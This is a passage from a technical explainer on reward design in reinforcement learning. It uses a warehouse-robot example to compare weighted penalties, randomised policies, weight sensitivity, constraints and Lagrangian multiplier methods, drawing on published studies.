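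Another solution is to change the score so that ties can't occur. Lu and colleagues add a strongly concave term, such as a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices. This curves the flat faces of the front outwards, so each set of positive weights has exactly one best outcome, which moves smoothly as the weights change. Suppose the warehouse score includes the entropy of the robot's choice among its three policies. At λ = 0.84, the highest-scoring mixture uses the fast policy on about 35 per cent of shifts, the slow policy on 52 per cent and the careful policy on 13 per cent. It averages 7.05 deliveries and 4.01 points of harm. A mixture of only fast and slow would average 7.21 deliveries with the same harm, so the bonus reduces deliveries by 0.16.

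Lu and colleagues tested the idea on four simulated robots that learn to move, with five training runs for each method. Their algorithm learned faster than existing weighted-sum algorithms and reached higher scores on randomly chosen weights. They varied the strength of the bonus on one robot, where too strong a bonus lowered the final performance. In language model training, a penalty for moving away from a reference model removes ties in a similar way.

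### Scoring the average outcome or scoring each run

For simplicity, this example assumes that every shift matches the average for the policy used. The mixture then does no harm on 60 per cent of shifts and ten points on the other 40 per cent, so no shift does the average of four points. If the owner's limit is five points in any one shift, careful driving always meets it, but the mixture breaks it on 40 per cent of shifts.

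Whether this matters depends on whether the designer scores the average outcome or scores each run and averages the scores. Researchers call the first scalarised expected returns and the second expected scalarised returns. The two always agree for a weighted sum, but they can differ for any other score, such as one where the owner counts deliveries but subtracts 20 if harm exceeds five points.

| Policy | Score of the average outcome | Average score of the runs |
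|---|---|---|
| Fast | −8 | −8 |
| Careful | 6 | 6 |
| Slow | 4 | 4 |
| 40% fast, 60% slow | 7.2 | −0.8 |

The mixture is the best of the four policies by the first criterion, but it is worse than the slow policy by the second. The careful policy is best by the second criterion, although no weight selects it.

Roijers and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which one policy averages 1.5 times as much as another on both objectives but scores zero in every run. This can happen if the score is the product of the two returns. If a coin toss decides whether the first policy earns three units of one objective or three of the other, it averages 1.5 on each, but the product is always zero. A policy that reliably earns one unit of each scores 1. In *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks*, Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues describe per-run scoring as a way to penalise policies that favour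 different objectives in different runs.

Averaging first makes sense when the same people experience many runs and the good ones make up for the bad. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, give the example of a company that processes many videos a day and cares about its average power use, throughput and delay. Per-run scoring suits a patient who will have a treatment once and gets nothing from the average result across other patients. Chouaki and colleagues add rescue robots, government budgets and other cases in which a policy runs only once or its effects are irreversible. Either method can suit the same activity, depending on the circumstances. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, a commuter can plan for the average journey if their employer doesn't mind an occasional late arrival, but each journey counts separately if the employer fines every late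 arrival.

For the warehouse, averaging is reasonable if harm means scratched shelves and the owner pays for repairs from an annual budget. If ten points in one shift could mean an injured worker, six quiet shifts don't make up for the injury. An owner who values each shift at R − λC has no reason to object to the mixture, because for that owner ten points on one day are as bad as one point on each of ten days. Anyone who prefers careful driving to the mixture rejects that assumption, and no weighted sum of these two quantities can express their preference.

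Choosing a policy at random before the run also never helps under per-run scoring, because the mixture's average score is just the average of its policies' scores, whatever the scoring rule. But the agent may need to remember what has happened so far. For example, if the penalty begins above five points of harm, a robot that has already done four should drive differently from one that has done none. Hayes and colleagues note that many standard learning methods fail here because they rely on splitting a total score into what the agent has already collected and what is still to come.

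Memory can replace chance in other ways. The warehouse has only three deterministic policies by assumption, but suppose a shift consisted of ten trips and the robot could choose its speed for each, with every fast trip doing one point of harm. If it chose fast with a 40 per cent chance before each trip, it would still average four points, but it would exceed five points on only about 17 per cent of shifts. If it counted its trips and made four fast and six slow, it would do four points of harm on every shift. All three methods have the same occupancy measure when we count only how often the robot drives at each speed, so they have the same expected returns. The monitoring agent can also use counting to spend exactly a third of its time in each place, by repeating the sequence base, region 1, region 1, base, region 2, region 2.

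Harm can also depend on single moments, as when a car hits something, rather than on a whole run or the average. Mertens and colleagues note that the risk of injury rises steeply with the force of impact, and that many light bumps don't add up to one severe crash. Their main example has three workers who handle toxic substances, with harm that rises steeply at a dose of around 25 in a day or 400 in a month. The most skilled worker receives about 17.5 a day on the most dangerous task, which is safe for a day but adds up to 525 over 30 days. The next most skilled would receive 28 in a single day. A schedule based only on daily doses therefore overexposes the first worker, and one that shares out the monthly dose overexposes someone else on some days. Mertens and colleagues conclude that some problems need scores on several timescales at once, which existing methods don't provide.

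### Should a system leave its choices to chance?

Some objections to randomised policies apply even when their average results are good. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, asks the reader to imagine a self-driving car that changes lanes at random, and argues that deterministic policies are easier for people to predict and trust. They are also simpler to implement and help several agents coordinate. Szepesvári raises the problem of accountability. If the content each visitor to a website sees is chosen at random, it is hard to explain to any one visitor why they saw what they did. Engineers can make the random choices reproducible by recording how they were generated, but this doesn't make the choices easier to justify. Hayes and colleagues expect that patients would object to a random choice of medicine, and also rule out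 any policy with some chance of opening a dam's gates and draining the reservoir above a town, however good its other outcomes are.

The dam example is a weaker argument against randomising than the others. A deterministic policy can also flood the town if the weather is uncertain enough, and a randomised policy can be restricted to options that don't involve the gates. The example shows that a good average can hide rare catastrophes, and per-run scoring addresses that problem directly.

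Requiring a deterministic policy can greatly reduce the reward when the limit really applies to an average. In the two-state example, it halves the reward from 0.5 to 0.25. If the agent instead starts on the left with probability 0.51, the best randomised policy almost always moves right and earns 0.98. The only deterministic policy within the limit always stays left and earns 0.49, the lowest reward of any policy.

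Requiring a deterministic policy can also make the problem much harder to solve. When randomised policies are allowed, the designer can search over occupancy measures. The balance conditions and the limits are linear in these measures, so the search is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. But checking whether some deterministic policy without memory meets a set of limits is NP-hard. No known algorithm can do this for every problem in a time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

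Szepesvári explains the proof, which comes from a 2000 paper by Eugene Feinberg, through a classic puzzle. Given a map of towns and one-way roads, is there a round trip that visits every town exactly once? Make each town a state and each road an action. Let the agent earn 1 each time it leaves its home town, with rewards worth half as much after each step. A deterministic policy without memory always leaves a town by the same road, so it either drives the same loop forever or never gets home again. A loop of m towns earns

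1 + (1/2)^m + (1/2)^2m + … = 1/(1 − (1/2)^m).

With four towns, the full tour earns 16/15, a loop of three earns 8/7, and never returning earns 1. Suppose one limit requires the total to be at least 16/15 and another requires it to be at most 16/15. A deterministic policy can satisfy both only by making the full tour, so a fast way to check whether such a policy exists would also quickly determine whether the map has a full tour. But if randomised policies are allowed and the map has a loop of three and a road to a dead end, a suitable mixture of the two averages 16/15 whether or not a full tour exists.

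NP-hardness concerns exact answers in the worst case. McMahan gives an algorithm that finds a deterministic policy within the limit and close to the best possible reward, in time polynomial in the size of the problem and the accuracy required. It works for a limit on expected harm, on the harm of every possible run, or on the running total at every moment of every run. It doesn't work for more than one of these limits at once, or for a limit on the probability of exceeding some level of harm. In those cases, even good approximations are provably hard to compute.

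Randomising doesn't help when the limit applies to the running total at every moment of every run. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that if a randomised policy satisfies such a limit, some deterministic policy also satisfies it and earns the same expected reward. An owner who forbids the warehouse robot from ever exceeding five points of harm in a shift can't use the 40/60 mixture. Of the three original policies, careful is the best one that meets the limit.

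## How sensitive is behaviour to the weights?

The original warehouse robot behaves the same way at every weight from 0 up to 0.8, and then its behaviour changes completely. At λ = 0.79 it drives fast and does ten points of harm per shift. At λ = 0.81 it drives slowly and does none. Two policies with returns (R₁, C₁) and (R₂, C₂) tie when

λ = (R₁ − R₂) / (C₁ − C₂),

which for fast and slow is 8/10. This is a critical weight, one at which the preferred policy switches.

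With a finite list of policies, as λ rises, harm stays constant between critical weights and drops at each one. If careful driving made nine deliveries, harm would drop from 10 to 4 at λ = 0.5 and from 4 to 0 at λ = 1.25. A designer who tried λ = 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 would get careful driving every time and might conclude that the weight hardly matters.

The best available score barely changes when behaviour jumps. It is 4.1 at λ = 0.79 and 4 at λ = 0.81, while harm falls from ten points to none. A designer has to track harm separately to notice the jump.

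Small measurement errors can have the same effect as small changes of weight. Suppose a designer picks λ = 0.81 to get slow driving, but the fast policy really makes 12.2 deliveries instead of the measured 12, an error of less than 2 per cent. The critical weight is then 0.82, so the robot drives fast and causes ten more points of harm.

At least the direction of the change is predictable, because raising λ never increases harm if training finds the best policy each time. Suppose policy 1 is best at λ₁ and policy 2 is best at a larger weight, λ₂. Then

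R₁ − λ₁C₁ ≥ R₂ − λ₁C₂ and R₂ − λ₂C₂ ≥ R₁ − λ₂C₁.

Adding the two inequalities cancels the rewards and leaves (λ₂ − λ₁)(C₁ − C₂) ≥ 0, so if λ₂ > λ₁, policy 2 does no more harm than policy 1. A designer who sees too much harm therefore knows to raise the weight, but not by how much.

### Sensitivity on a smooth front

A robot that can drive at any speed might have a smooth front, R = f(C), where f(C) is the largest number of deliveries it can make with harm C. If the front curves outwards, towards more deliveries and less harm, the best policy is at the point where the slope of the front equals the weight:

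f′(C) = λ.

If λ changes a little, C has to change so that the two sides stay equal. Differentiating both sides gives f″(C) × dC/dλ = 1, or

dC/dλ = 1/f″(C).

The second derivative, f″, measures how quickly the slope changes along the front. It is negative here, so harm falls as the weight rises. Where the front is nearly straight, f″ is close to zero, and a small change in the weight moves the robot a long way along the front.

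Take f(C) = 4√C. Its slope is 2/√C, so the best level of harm is C = 4/λ².

| λ | Harm | Deliveries | dC/dλ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 2.6 | 6.4 | −4 |
| 1.00 | 4 | 8 | −8 |
| 0.75 | 7.1 | 10.7 | −19 |
| 0.50 | 16 | 16 | −64 |
| 0.25 | 64 | 32 | −512 |

Halving λ from 1 to 0.5 raises harm from 4 to 16. Extrapolating from the derivative at λ = 1 gives only 8, because the derivative describes small changes and the front gets straighter as harm grows. A designer who tests a few weights close together and extrapolates would also underestimate the harm.

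On this front, cutting the weight by 1 per cent always increases harm by about 2 per cent. Harm is much more sensitive to the weight on straighter fronts. With f(C) = 4C^0.9, for example, halving the weight multiplies harm by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

The jump in the warehouse example is the extreme case. If the robot may randomise, the edge from slow to fast is a straight line, where f″ is zero and the formula gives no finite value. All movement along that edge happens at one weight. At a corner of the front, the slope changes abruptly, so a range of weights leads to the same outcome, which is why behaviour is constant between critical weights.

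*Proven Advantage of Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms* (2024) gives an example of a straight front with k + 1 outcomes, where each step along the front gains one unit of one objective and loses one unit of the other. Equal weights make all the outcomes tie, and any other positive weights select one of the two ends. If each choice of weights returns one solution, even infinitely many choices therefore reach at most three of the outcomes.

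### How fast the weight moves the outcome

The evenly spaced weights in the table produce unevenly spaced outcomes. Lowering λ from 1.25 to 1 adds 1.4 points of harm, but lowering it from 0.5 to 0.25 adds 48. Das and Dennis described this problem in 1997, and De Weer and colleagues found that weighted sums can still leave clusters and gaps when engineers use them to design structures.

In *SURF*, Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) measure the effect and correct for it. They give the two objectives weights of w and 1 − w, so changing w moves the outcome along the front. The traversal speed at w is the distance the outcome moves per unit change in w. Adding up the speed from 0 to w gives the length of front covered, and dividing by the total length gives the fraction covered, Φ(w). To get N + 1 evenly spaced outcomes, a designer chooses the weights at which Φ equals 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1.

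The same calculation works when λ is the weight being varied. On the front f(C) = 4√C, deliveries change λ times as fast as harm, so the outcome moves along the front at √(1 + λ²) times the size of dC/dλ. This speed is about 11 at λ = 1 and 72 at λ = 0.5, so a designer who wants evenly spaced outcomes should place weights more than six times as densely around 0.5 as around 1.

Jiang and colleagues derive exactly how fast the outcome moves as the weight w changes, for an agent that makes a single choice between actions and incurs a penalty of strength β for moving away from a reference policy. The speed is √((1 − w)² + w²)/β times the variance of the difference between the two rewards, computed under the agent's own choice probabilities. The outcome therefore hardly moves while the agent nearly always picks the same action, and it moves fastest when the agent splits its choices between actions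 with very different trade-offs.

To see how β matters, suppose the warehouse robot chooses only between fast and slow, and the reference policy picks each half the time. Moving λ from 0.79 to 0.81 then changes the average harm as follows.

| Strength of the penalty (β) | Harm at λ = 0.79 | Harm at λ = 0.81 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.25 | 4.75 |
| 0.1 | 7.3 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 |

Strong regularisation towards the reference policy makes behaviour change gradually with the weights instead of jumping. If the regularisation is weak, the change is still continuous, but so steep that the designer may not notice the difference from a jump.

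The theory behind SURF relies on this smoothing. Jiang and colleagues assume that some change of variables makes every objective strongly convex, meaning it curves by at least a fixed amount everywhere. They also assume that the same constraints bind at every weight and that the two objectives always conflict to some extent. Each weight then has exactly one best outcome, and the speed is never zero or infinite. These assumptions rule out critical weights, and so the sharpest form of sensitivity. In reinforcement learning, the penalty for leaving the reference policy provides the curvature, as long as the agent visits every state often enough.

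Designers rarely know the front in advance, so SURF estimates it during training. It starts with evenly spaced weights, trains briefly at each, and measures the straight-line distance between neighbouring outcomes. It then moves the weights to even out the gaps and continues training from where each run stopped. Under the assumptions above, the error in the estimate of Φ shrinks to a floor proportional to 1/N².

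Jiang and colleagues compared this method with evenly spaced weights on three control tasks and one language model task, giving both methods the same training budget. The table shows the longest gap between neighbouring outcomes divided by the shortest, so a value of 1 means the outcomes are evenly spaced. Hypervolume is the area that the outcomes dominate.

| Task | Gap ratio, even weights | Gap ratio, SURF | Hypervolume, SURF ÷ even weights |
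|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure hunt: value against travel time | 17.2 | 1.45 | 2.11 |
| Fishing against gathering wood | 1.75 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| Driving a car up a hill: speed against effort | 75.0 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| Summarising Reddit posts: quality against faithfulness | 5.9 | 2.9 | 1.07 |

How much SURF improves on evenly spaced weights depends heavily on the Pareto front. In the treasure hunt, evenly spaced weights missed much of the available trade-off, but in the fishing task they were nearly as good as SURF's. The hill-climbing ratios are very noisy, with standard deviations over eight repeats of 97 for even weights and 3.75 for SURF.

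For the summaries, Jiang and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with one reward model for summary quality and another for factual faithfulness. The gap ratio halved to 2.9 with SURF, but this is weak evidence because the SURF ratio has a standard deviation of 5.4 across ten batches of 64 prompts. A steadier measure, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, fell from 0.65 to 0.30, with standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.17 respectively. This supports the claim that SURF spaces the outcomes more evenly, at least for one small model and one pair of rewards.

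SURF leaves the choice of outcome to the designer, and what counts as even spacing depends on the units. Distance along the warehouse front combines deliveries with points of harm. If each point represented half as much damage, the same harm would be twice as many points and make up more of the distance, so SURF would select different weights.

### The same weight in different units

Changing the units can also make behaviour jump. At λ = 0.5, the original warehouse robot drives fast because that scores 7, while driving slowly scores 4. If each point represented half as much damage, driving fast would score 2, and the robot would drive slowly unless the designer also halved λ.

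This is easy to do by accident. In *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks with a penalty on the number of active parameters, because networks with fewer of them need less computation to run. An earlier method by Louizos and colleagues divided this number by the number of training examples. Gallego-Posada and colleagues instead divided it by the total number of parameters to get the network's density, the proportion of parameters that are active.

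The same λ gives penalties of very different strength under the two conventions, and the ratio varies between networks. One of the image-recognition networks had 36.5 million parameters and 50,000 training examples, so a given λ is 730 times as strong under the older convention. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with 266,000 parameters and the same number of examples, it is only about five times as strong. A designer who copies a coefficient from another project therefore has to check what its penalty divides by.

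*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers autonomous driving, notes that what counts as good driving depends on the region, the weather and whether the road is in a city. It also concludes that developers still pay too little attention to designing rewards.

### Tuning several weights together

Adding a second penalty changes what the first weight does. Suppose fast driving uses four more units of energy per shift than slow driving, and the owner adds an energy penalty with weight μ. Fast and slow now tie when

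8 = 10λ + 4μ.

Without the energy penalty, the critical value of λ is 0.8. With μ = 0.5 it is 0.6, and with μ = 1 it is 0.4. A designer who chose λ = 0.7 to keep the robot driving fast would get slow driving after adding the energy penalty with μ = 0.5, even though the weight on harm hadn't changed.

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show how quickly this makes tuning harder. In their video game application, a computer-controlled character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker at least 90 per cent of the time. It also had to stay off lava and avoid running out of energy, each 99 per cent of the time.

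They tried seven values for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained a separate agent for every combination. Each agent trained for 3 million steps and then played 1,000 test episodes.

| Requirements | Training runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the marker | 7 | All met the requirement, and many also did well at the main task |
| Marker and lava | 49 | Two met both requirements and did well |
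| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | None met all three and did well |

Looking at a marker hardly interferes with walking to a goal, so the weight on looking was easy to set. But lava is often in the way, and when Roy and colleagues added it, most of the agents either broke a requirement or did poorly at the main task.

The 343 failures don't prove that no good weights exist. Seven values per weight is a coarse grid, and training may not have found the best policy for every combination. The requirements also apply to averages, so the policy the designer wants may be a randomised one, which can at best tie for the highest weighted sum. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that expert knowledge and better search methods would help, though only partly. A full grid quickly becomes impractical as penalties are added, since trying seven values for each of ten penalty weights would take about 282 million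 training runs.

### What it costs to find one weight

Setting even a single weight can take several attempts. Gallego-Posada and colleagues wanted to train a digit-reading network with a density of 50 per cent, give or take one percentage point. They used bisection, which starts with one penalty weight that is too low and one that is too high, tries a value between them, and keeps the half of the range that still brackets the target. The method relies on density falling as the penalty rises. The search took at least six complete training runs, even though they knew that their starting values were on either side of the target.

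Ramirez and colleagues later repeated the experiment and needed seven runs, the first two of which were the end values.

| Run | Coefficient | Density (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3 |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1 |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2 |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0 |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9 |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5 |

The coefficient's effect on density was uneven. Raising the coefficient about 32-fold, from 0.001 to 0.032, lowered density by 16 points, while raising it less than 2.5-fold, from 0.178 to 0.422, lowered density by almost as much.

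Gallego-Posada and colleagues found a jump more like the warehouse's in a larger image-recognition network. Density stayed above 80 per cent while the coefficient rose through several orders of magnitude, then dropped suddenly to below 40 per cent. The sweep would have given a designer who wanted 60 per cent very little help in choosing a coefficient. It also doesn't show whether the densities in between need a very precise coefficient or can't be reached with any coefficient.

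How much this matters depends on how much a miss hurts performance and how long retraining takes. Ramirez and colleagues say that overshooting to a density of 25.3 per cent hurt the digit network's performance, but its training accuracy at that density was 99.97 per cent, compared with 99.99 per cent at the final coefficient. In their timing tests, a training run with a sparsity penalty took about eight minutes, so seven runs would take about an hour. Seven runs could be impractical for a large model that takes weeks to train.

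### The right weight depends on the training

A weight that works well in one training set-up may work badly in another, even if the task and units stay the same. For a self-driving car, the crash penalty at which driving and staying parked score equally rises with the car's skill. This penalty is 99 times the value of a trip for a car that completes 99 per cent of its trips, and 999 times for one that completes 99.9 per cent. If the penalty is set at 500 times the value of a trip, the less skilled car should stay parked and the more skilled one should drive.

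*Trajectory First* (2025) greatly increased the collision penalty for a robot learning to press a button. With an existing learning method, the resulting policies never touched the button and received almost no reward. The paper's own method first searched for successful movements and started learning from those. Its policies received less reward than under the lower penalty, but all of them still pressed the button.

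The learning algorithm's settings also matter. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) describes experiments on guiding an already trained robot along requested routes. A weight of 1 worked best when the algorithm took small steps, but the score fell to 55.6 per cent with steps four times as large. A weight of 0.1 still worked with the largest steps but did worse with the smallest. At very high weights the robot succeeded as often as it had without guidance, but only because it had stopped following the requested routes, a failure that the success rate alone would not reveal.

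Sometimes a training setting other than the weight causes the problem. An earlier group ran hundreds of experiments with a sparsity penalty on a large image network, and every network either stayed dense or became sparse and did about as well as random guessing. Gallego-Posada and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a related network and traced it largely to the learning rate for the switches that turn parts of the network off. Raising that rate from 0.1 to 6 produced sparse networks that still performed well, a fix that searching over penalties at the old rate would not have revealed.

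Knox and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake, tuning the weights until they happen to suit one algorithm and one length of training. They suspect that designers typically train for longer after settling on a reward, which changes the conditions the weights were tuned for. Comparisons between algorithms also become unfair, because the reward favours the one used for tuning.

Trial and error also doesn't test whether the weight expresses an acceptable trade-off. A car can learn to drive well in the tests even if its reward would still favour driving at a far higher crash rate, as the published rewards that Knox and colleagues evaluated would.

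### When moderate tuning is enough

Many weights are much easier to set than these examples suggest. *Deep reinforcement learning with spatial and temporal awareness for active boundary control* (2026) trained agents to control convection in a fluid, with penalties for control signals that varied too sharply across space or time, and changed each penalty's weight by a factor of ten in both directions. Changing the weight of the temporal penalty altered the signals' jitter less than changing the random seed did. Increasing the weight of the spatial penalty a hundredfold made the signals about three times as smooth. The same increase would have cut harm by a factor of 10,000 on the front f(C) = 4√C.

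Behaviour can be more sensitive to some weights in a reward than to others. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) reports tests on simulated human arms in which researchers varied one weight at a time. The weight on distance to the target mattered little under one model of muscular effort, but under two others, setting it too low could make the arm fail its task. Such tests are useful and need little computation, but they can miss interactions such as the one between harm and energy in the warehouse.

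A designer can also make behaviour less sensitive to a weight by changing the penalty. In *Autonomous Aerial Manipulation via Contextual Contrastive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a flying robot had to learn a hooking task without moving jerkily. With an ordinary smoothness penalty, it succeeded only at a weight of 0.02, and even then training became unstable towards the end. When the researchers penalised only jerkiness above a threshold, the robot succeeded at all three weights they tried, including 2.0, which was more than three times the combined weight of the hooking rewards. Changing the weight from 0.1 to 0.3, around the default setting, made little difference.

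On the smooth front, a threshold can make behaviour less sensitive to the weight. Suppose the designer of a robot with f(C) = 4√C subtracts λ only for each point of harm above 4. The slope of the front at C = 4 is 1, so for any weight above 1, going past the threshold adds more penalty than reward. Below the threshold, more harm still adds reward and brings no penalty, so the robot does exactly four points of harm at every weight above 1. Without the threshold, doubling the weight from 1 to 2 would have cut harm from 4 to 1. The designer now has to choose the threshold, but a limit in points of harm is easier to judge than an exchange rate.

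Ramirez and colleagues, who argue for constraints, accept that moderate tuning of a fixed penalty is often adequate for quantities that a designer wants to discourage but that have no clear limit. The experiments suggest that tuning is easiest when there are only one or two weights to set and the penalty hardly interferes with the task, as with looking at a marker. The experiments also suggest that it helps if the front bends sharply near the outcome the designer wants, if training runs take little compute, and if the designer measures the harm itself after each run.

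The search for a density of 50 per cent ended at 50.5 per cent. That is close enough if 50 per cent was a rough target, but not if the network has to fit on a device with no memory to spare.

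## What does a constraint do that a penalty does not?

A designer who wants at most four points of harm per shift already knows what outcome they are after, and tunes the weight only to get there. They can instead write the limit into the problem:

maximise R subject to C ≤ d,

where d is the constraint level, the most expected harm the designer will accept. A policy that meets the limit is feasible. With d = 4 in the original warehouse, careful and slow are feasible and fast is not. Careful makes more deliveries than slow, so the limit selects the one policy that no weight can select.

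| Limit on harm (d) | Best deterministic policy | Its deliveries | Deliveries if the robot may randomise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Slow | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | Slow | 4 | 5.6 |
| 4 | Careful | 6 | 7.2 |
| 6 | Careful | 6 | 8.8 |
| 8 | Careful | 6 | 10.4 |
| 10 | Fast | 12 | 12 |

The last column applies if the owner limits only average harm. The 40/60 mixture is then the best choice at d = 4.

A deterministic robot's behaviour still jumps as the limit d changes, at d = 4 and again at d = 10. But its harm never exceeds the limit the designer set, whereas lowering the penalty weight from 0.81 to 0.79 raised harm from zero to ten.

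### Why a limit reaches every Pareto-optimal outcome

Engineers call this approach the ε-constraint method, and *A Homotopy Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) traces it to a 1971 paper by Haimes and colleagues. The method can reach every Pareto-optimal outcome, supported or not, without assuming convexity. Take any Pareto-optimal policy P and set the limit equal to its harm. If another policy within the limit earned more reward than P, it would do so with no more harm, so P would not be Pareto-optimal. P is therefore a best policy within the limit.

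On the warehouse graph, a limit is a vertical line that excludes every outcome to its right. The best policy is the highest point that remains. *Quantum Approximate Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) illustrates the same idea with limits that exclude every outcome except an unsupported one, which is therefore selected.

A constraint can allow a much higher reward than a weighted penalty. In the example with ten extra jobs, an owner who uses weights and is willing to accept 1,000 points of harm has to settle for a reward of 10,229 with 511 points of harm. With a limit of 1,000, the robot can choose six jobs that together cause exactly 1,000 points of harm and earn a reward of 20,006.

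When policies tie on reward, a limit can also return one that isn't Pareto-optimal. Under a limit of 20, the reckless policy (12 deliveries and 15 points of harm) would tie with fast. De Weer and colleagues note that the method guarantees only weak Pareto-optimality. A unique best policy is Pareto-optimal, according to *Adaptive Methods for Multiobjective Unit Commitment* (2025), but uniqueness can be hard to verify. A designer can instead solve a second problem that minimises harm among the policies that tie on reward.

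Limits can make a problem harder to solve. With a weight, the robot could decide on each of the ten jobs separately, but with a limit, whether it can accept one job depends on which others it has accepted, which makes this a knapsack problem. A designer may also set a limit that no policy can meet. This is easy to do by accident with several limits, because it may be possible to meet each one alone but not all of them together.

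### A level can be audited

Suppose the warehouse owner publishes a limit of four points of harm per shift. An inspector can record the harm over many shifts and compare the average with that limit. They don't need to see the reward, the training code or any other policy.

If the owner instead publishes a weight of 0.9, the inspector has nothing to compare with the records. To confirm that the robot's policy is the best one at that weight, they would need to know the reward and harm of every alternative. Ramirez and colleagues make this a central argument for constraints. They argue that a stated level defines compliance in advance, while a penalised system can finish training in breach of a requirement that nobody wrote down.

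An audit's accuracy still depends on its measurements. The 40/60 mixture causes either zero or ten points of harm in a shift, so the average measured over 100 shifts will typically differ from the true average by about half a point. The owner also has to say what the limit applies to. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four kinds of limit, and the warehouse policies fare very differently under them.

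| Quantity the owner could limit | Careful | 40/60 mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm per shift | 4 | 4 |
| Chance that a shift exceeds four points | 0% | 40% |
| Average harm beyond four points | 0 | 2.4 |
| Harm in the worst shift | 4 | 10 |

Constrained reinforcement learning mostly uses the first kind, so an owner who means the worst shift has to say so.

### The Lagrangian method

Most reinforcement learning and deep learning systems can't search directly among feasible policies. Developers commonly use the Lagrangian method instead, which adjusts a penalty weight during training until the agent meets the limit. (Safe RLHF, a method for training language models, does this with a limit on harmful responses.) It works with the Lagrangian,

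R − λ(C − d),

in which λ is now a Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Start with λ = 0, so the agent cares only about reward.
2. Train the policy to increase the Lagrangian at the current λ.
3. Measure the policy's harm, C.
4. Add η(C − d) to λ, where η is a small step size. The multiplier rises if harm is above the limit and falls if there is slack. If it would become negative, set it to zero.
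5. Return to step 2.

The term λd is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest Lagrangian also has the highest R − λC. Each round of training therefore maximizes a weighted sum, and the only difference from a fixed penalty is that the weight changes between rounds.

The method therefore has the same gap. If d = 4 and η = 0.03 in the warehouse, and the robot is fully retrained in each round, λ rises by 0.18 per round while the robot drives fast, because harm is six points over the limit. It falls by 0.12 per round while the robot drives slowly, because harm is four points under. After four rounds λ reaches 0.72, and the process then settles into a cycle.

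| Round | λ | Best policy | Harm | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.72 | Fast | 10 | +0.18 |
| 6 | 0.90 | Slow | 0 | −0.12 |
| 7 | 0.78 | Fast | 10 | +0.18 |
| 8 | 0.96 | Slow | 0 | −0.12 |
| 9 | 0.84 | Slow | 0 | −0.12 |
| 10 | 0.72 | Fast | 10 | +0.18 |

The multiplier stays near 0.8, and the robot alternates between driving fast and driving slowly, but never drives carefully. Over a full cycle it drives fast in two rounds out of five, which is the 40/60 mixture. Smaller steps give the same proportion, because the multiplier still rises by six units after each fast round and falls by four after each slow one, and these changes cancel only if 40 per cent of rounds are fast. But a designer who stops training after any one round gets either the fast policy, which breaks the limit, or the slow one, which makes only four deliveries.

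The Lagrangian also gives an upper bound on the reward of any feasible policy. A feasible policy has C − d ≤ 0, so for any λ ≥ 0 its Lagrangian is at least as large as its reward. The highest Lagrangian at that λ is therefore at least the reward of the best feasible policy. The smallest such bound over all λ is called the dual bound. In the warehouse, the Lagrangian is 12 − 6λ for fast, 6 for careful and 4 + 4λ for slow. The highest of the three is smallest at λ = 0.8, where fast and slow both reach 7.2, so the dual bound is 7.2.

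The best deterministic policy within the limit earns 6, which leaves a duality gap of 1.2. The careful policy is the same distance below the edge between slow and fast. If the robot may randomise, a mixture of slow and fast earns 7.2 and the gap disappears. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues cite a 2019 proof that constrained reinforcement learning has no duality gap when policies may randomise.

The multiplier at the bound shows how quickly deliveries would increase if the limit were relaxed, even though it doesn't identify the right policy. For a robot that may randomise, relaxing the limit from four points of harm to five adds 0.8 deliveries. On the smooth front f(C) = 4√C, the multiplier at a limit of 0.01 is 20, so relaxing the limit slightly would add deliveries at a rate of 20 per point of harm. If a designer finds that rate absurd, the limit is probably too tight.

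### Oscillation in practice

Real training runs show the same alternation. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) trained a simulated four-legged robot to press buttons with a limit of 200 on its cost, and both the cost and the multiplier swung up and down throughout training. These swings matter most for an agent that learns in the real world, because each upward swing in cost is a period of actual harm.

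Stooke and colleagues use control engineering to explain the swings. The ordinary update adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. The multiplier therefore keeps rising while harm is above the limit, even if harm is falling fast, and overshoots. The agent then becomes overcautious, and the multiplier takes a long time to come down.

How fast the policy updates relative to the multiplier also matters. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári simulated an agent with two actions, one of which reduces reward by one unit, and required it to take that action at least half the time. When the policy moved slowly and the multiplier quickly, the policy settled on taking the action half the time, though only after many oscillations. When the multiplier moved more slowly than the policy, the multiplier converged but the policy kept swinging between always and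 never taking the action. Most published algorithms use a slow multiplier, and convergence proofs that Stooke and colleagues mention rely on it. Szepesvári objects that a slow multiplier gives the policy time to settle on the best response to the current multiplier, which is an extreme. A fast multiplier avoids this problem in the simulation, but Szepesvári had not seen a complete analysis of that approach.

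### Damping the multiplier

One remedy is to make the multiplier respond to changes in harm as well as its level:

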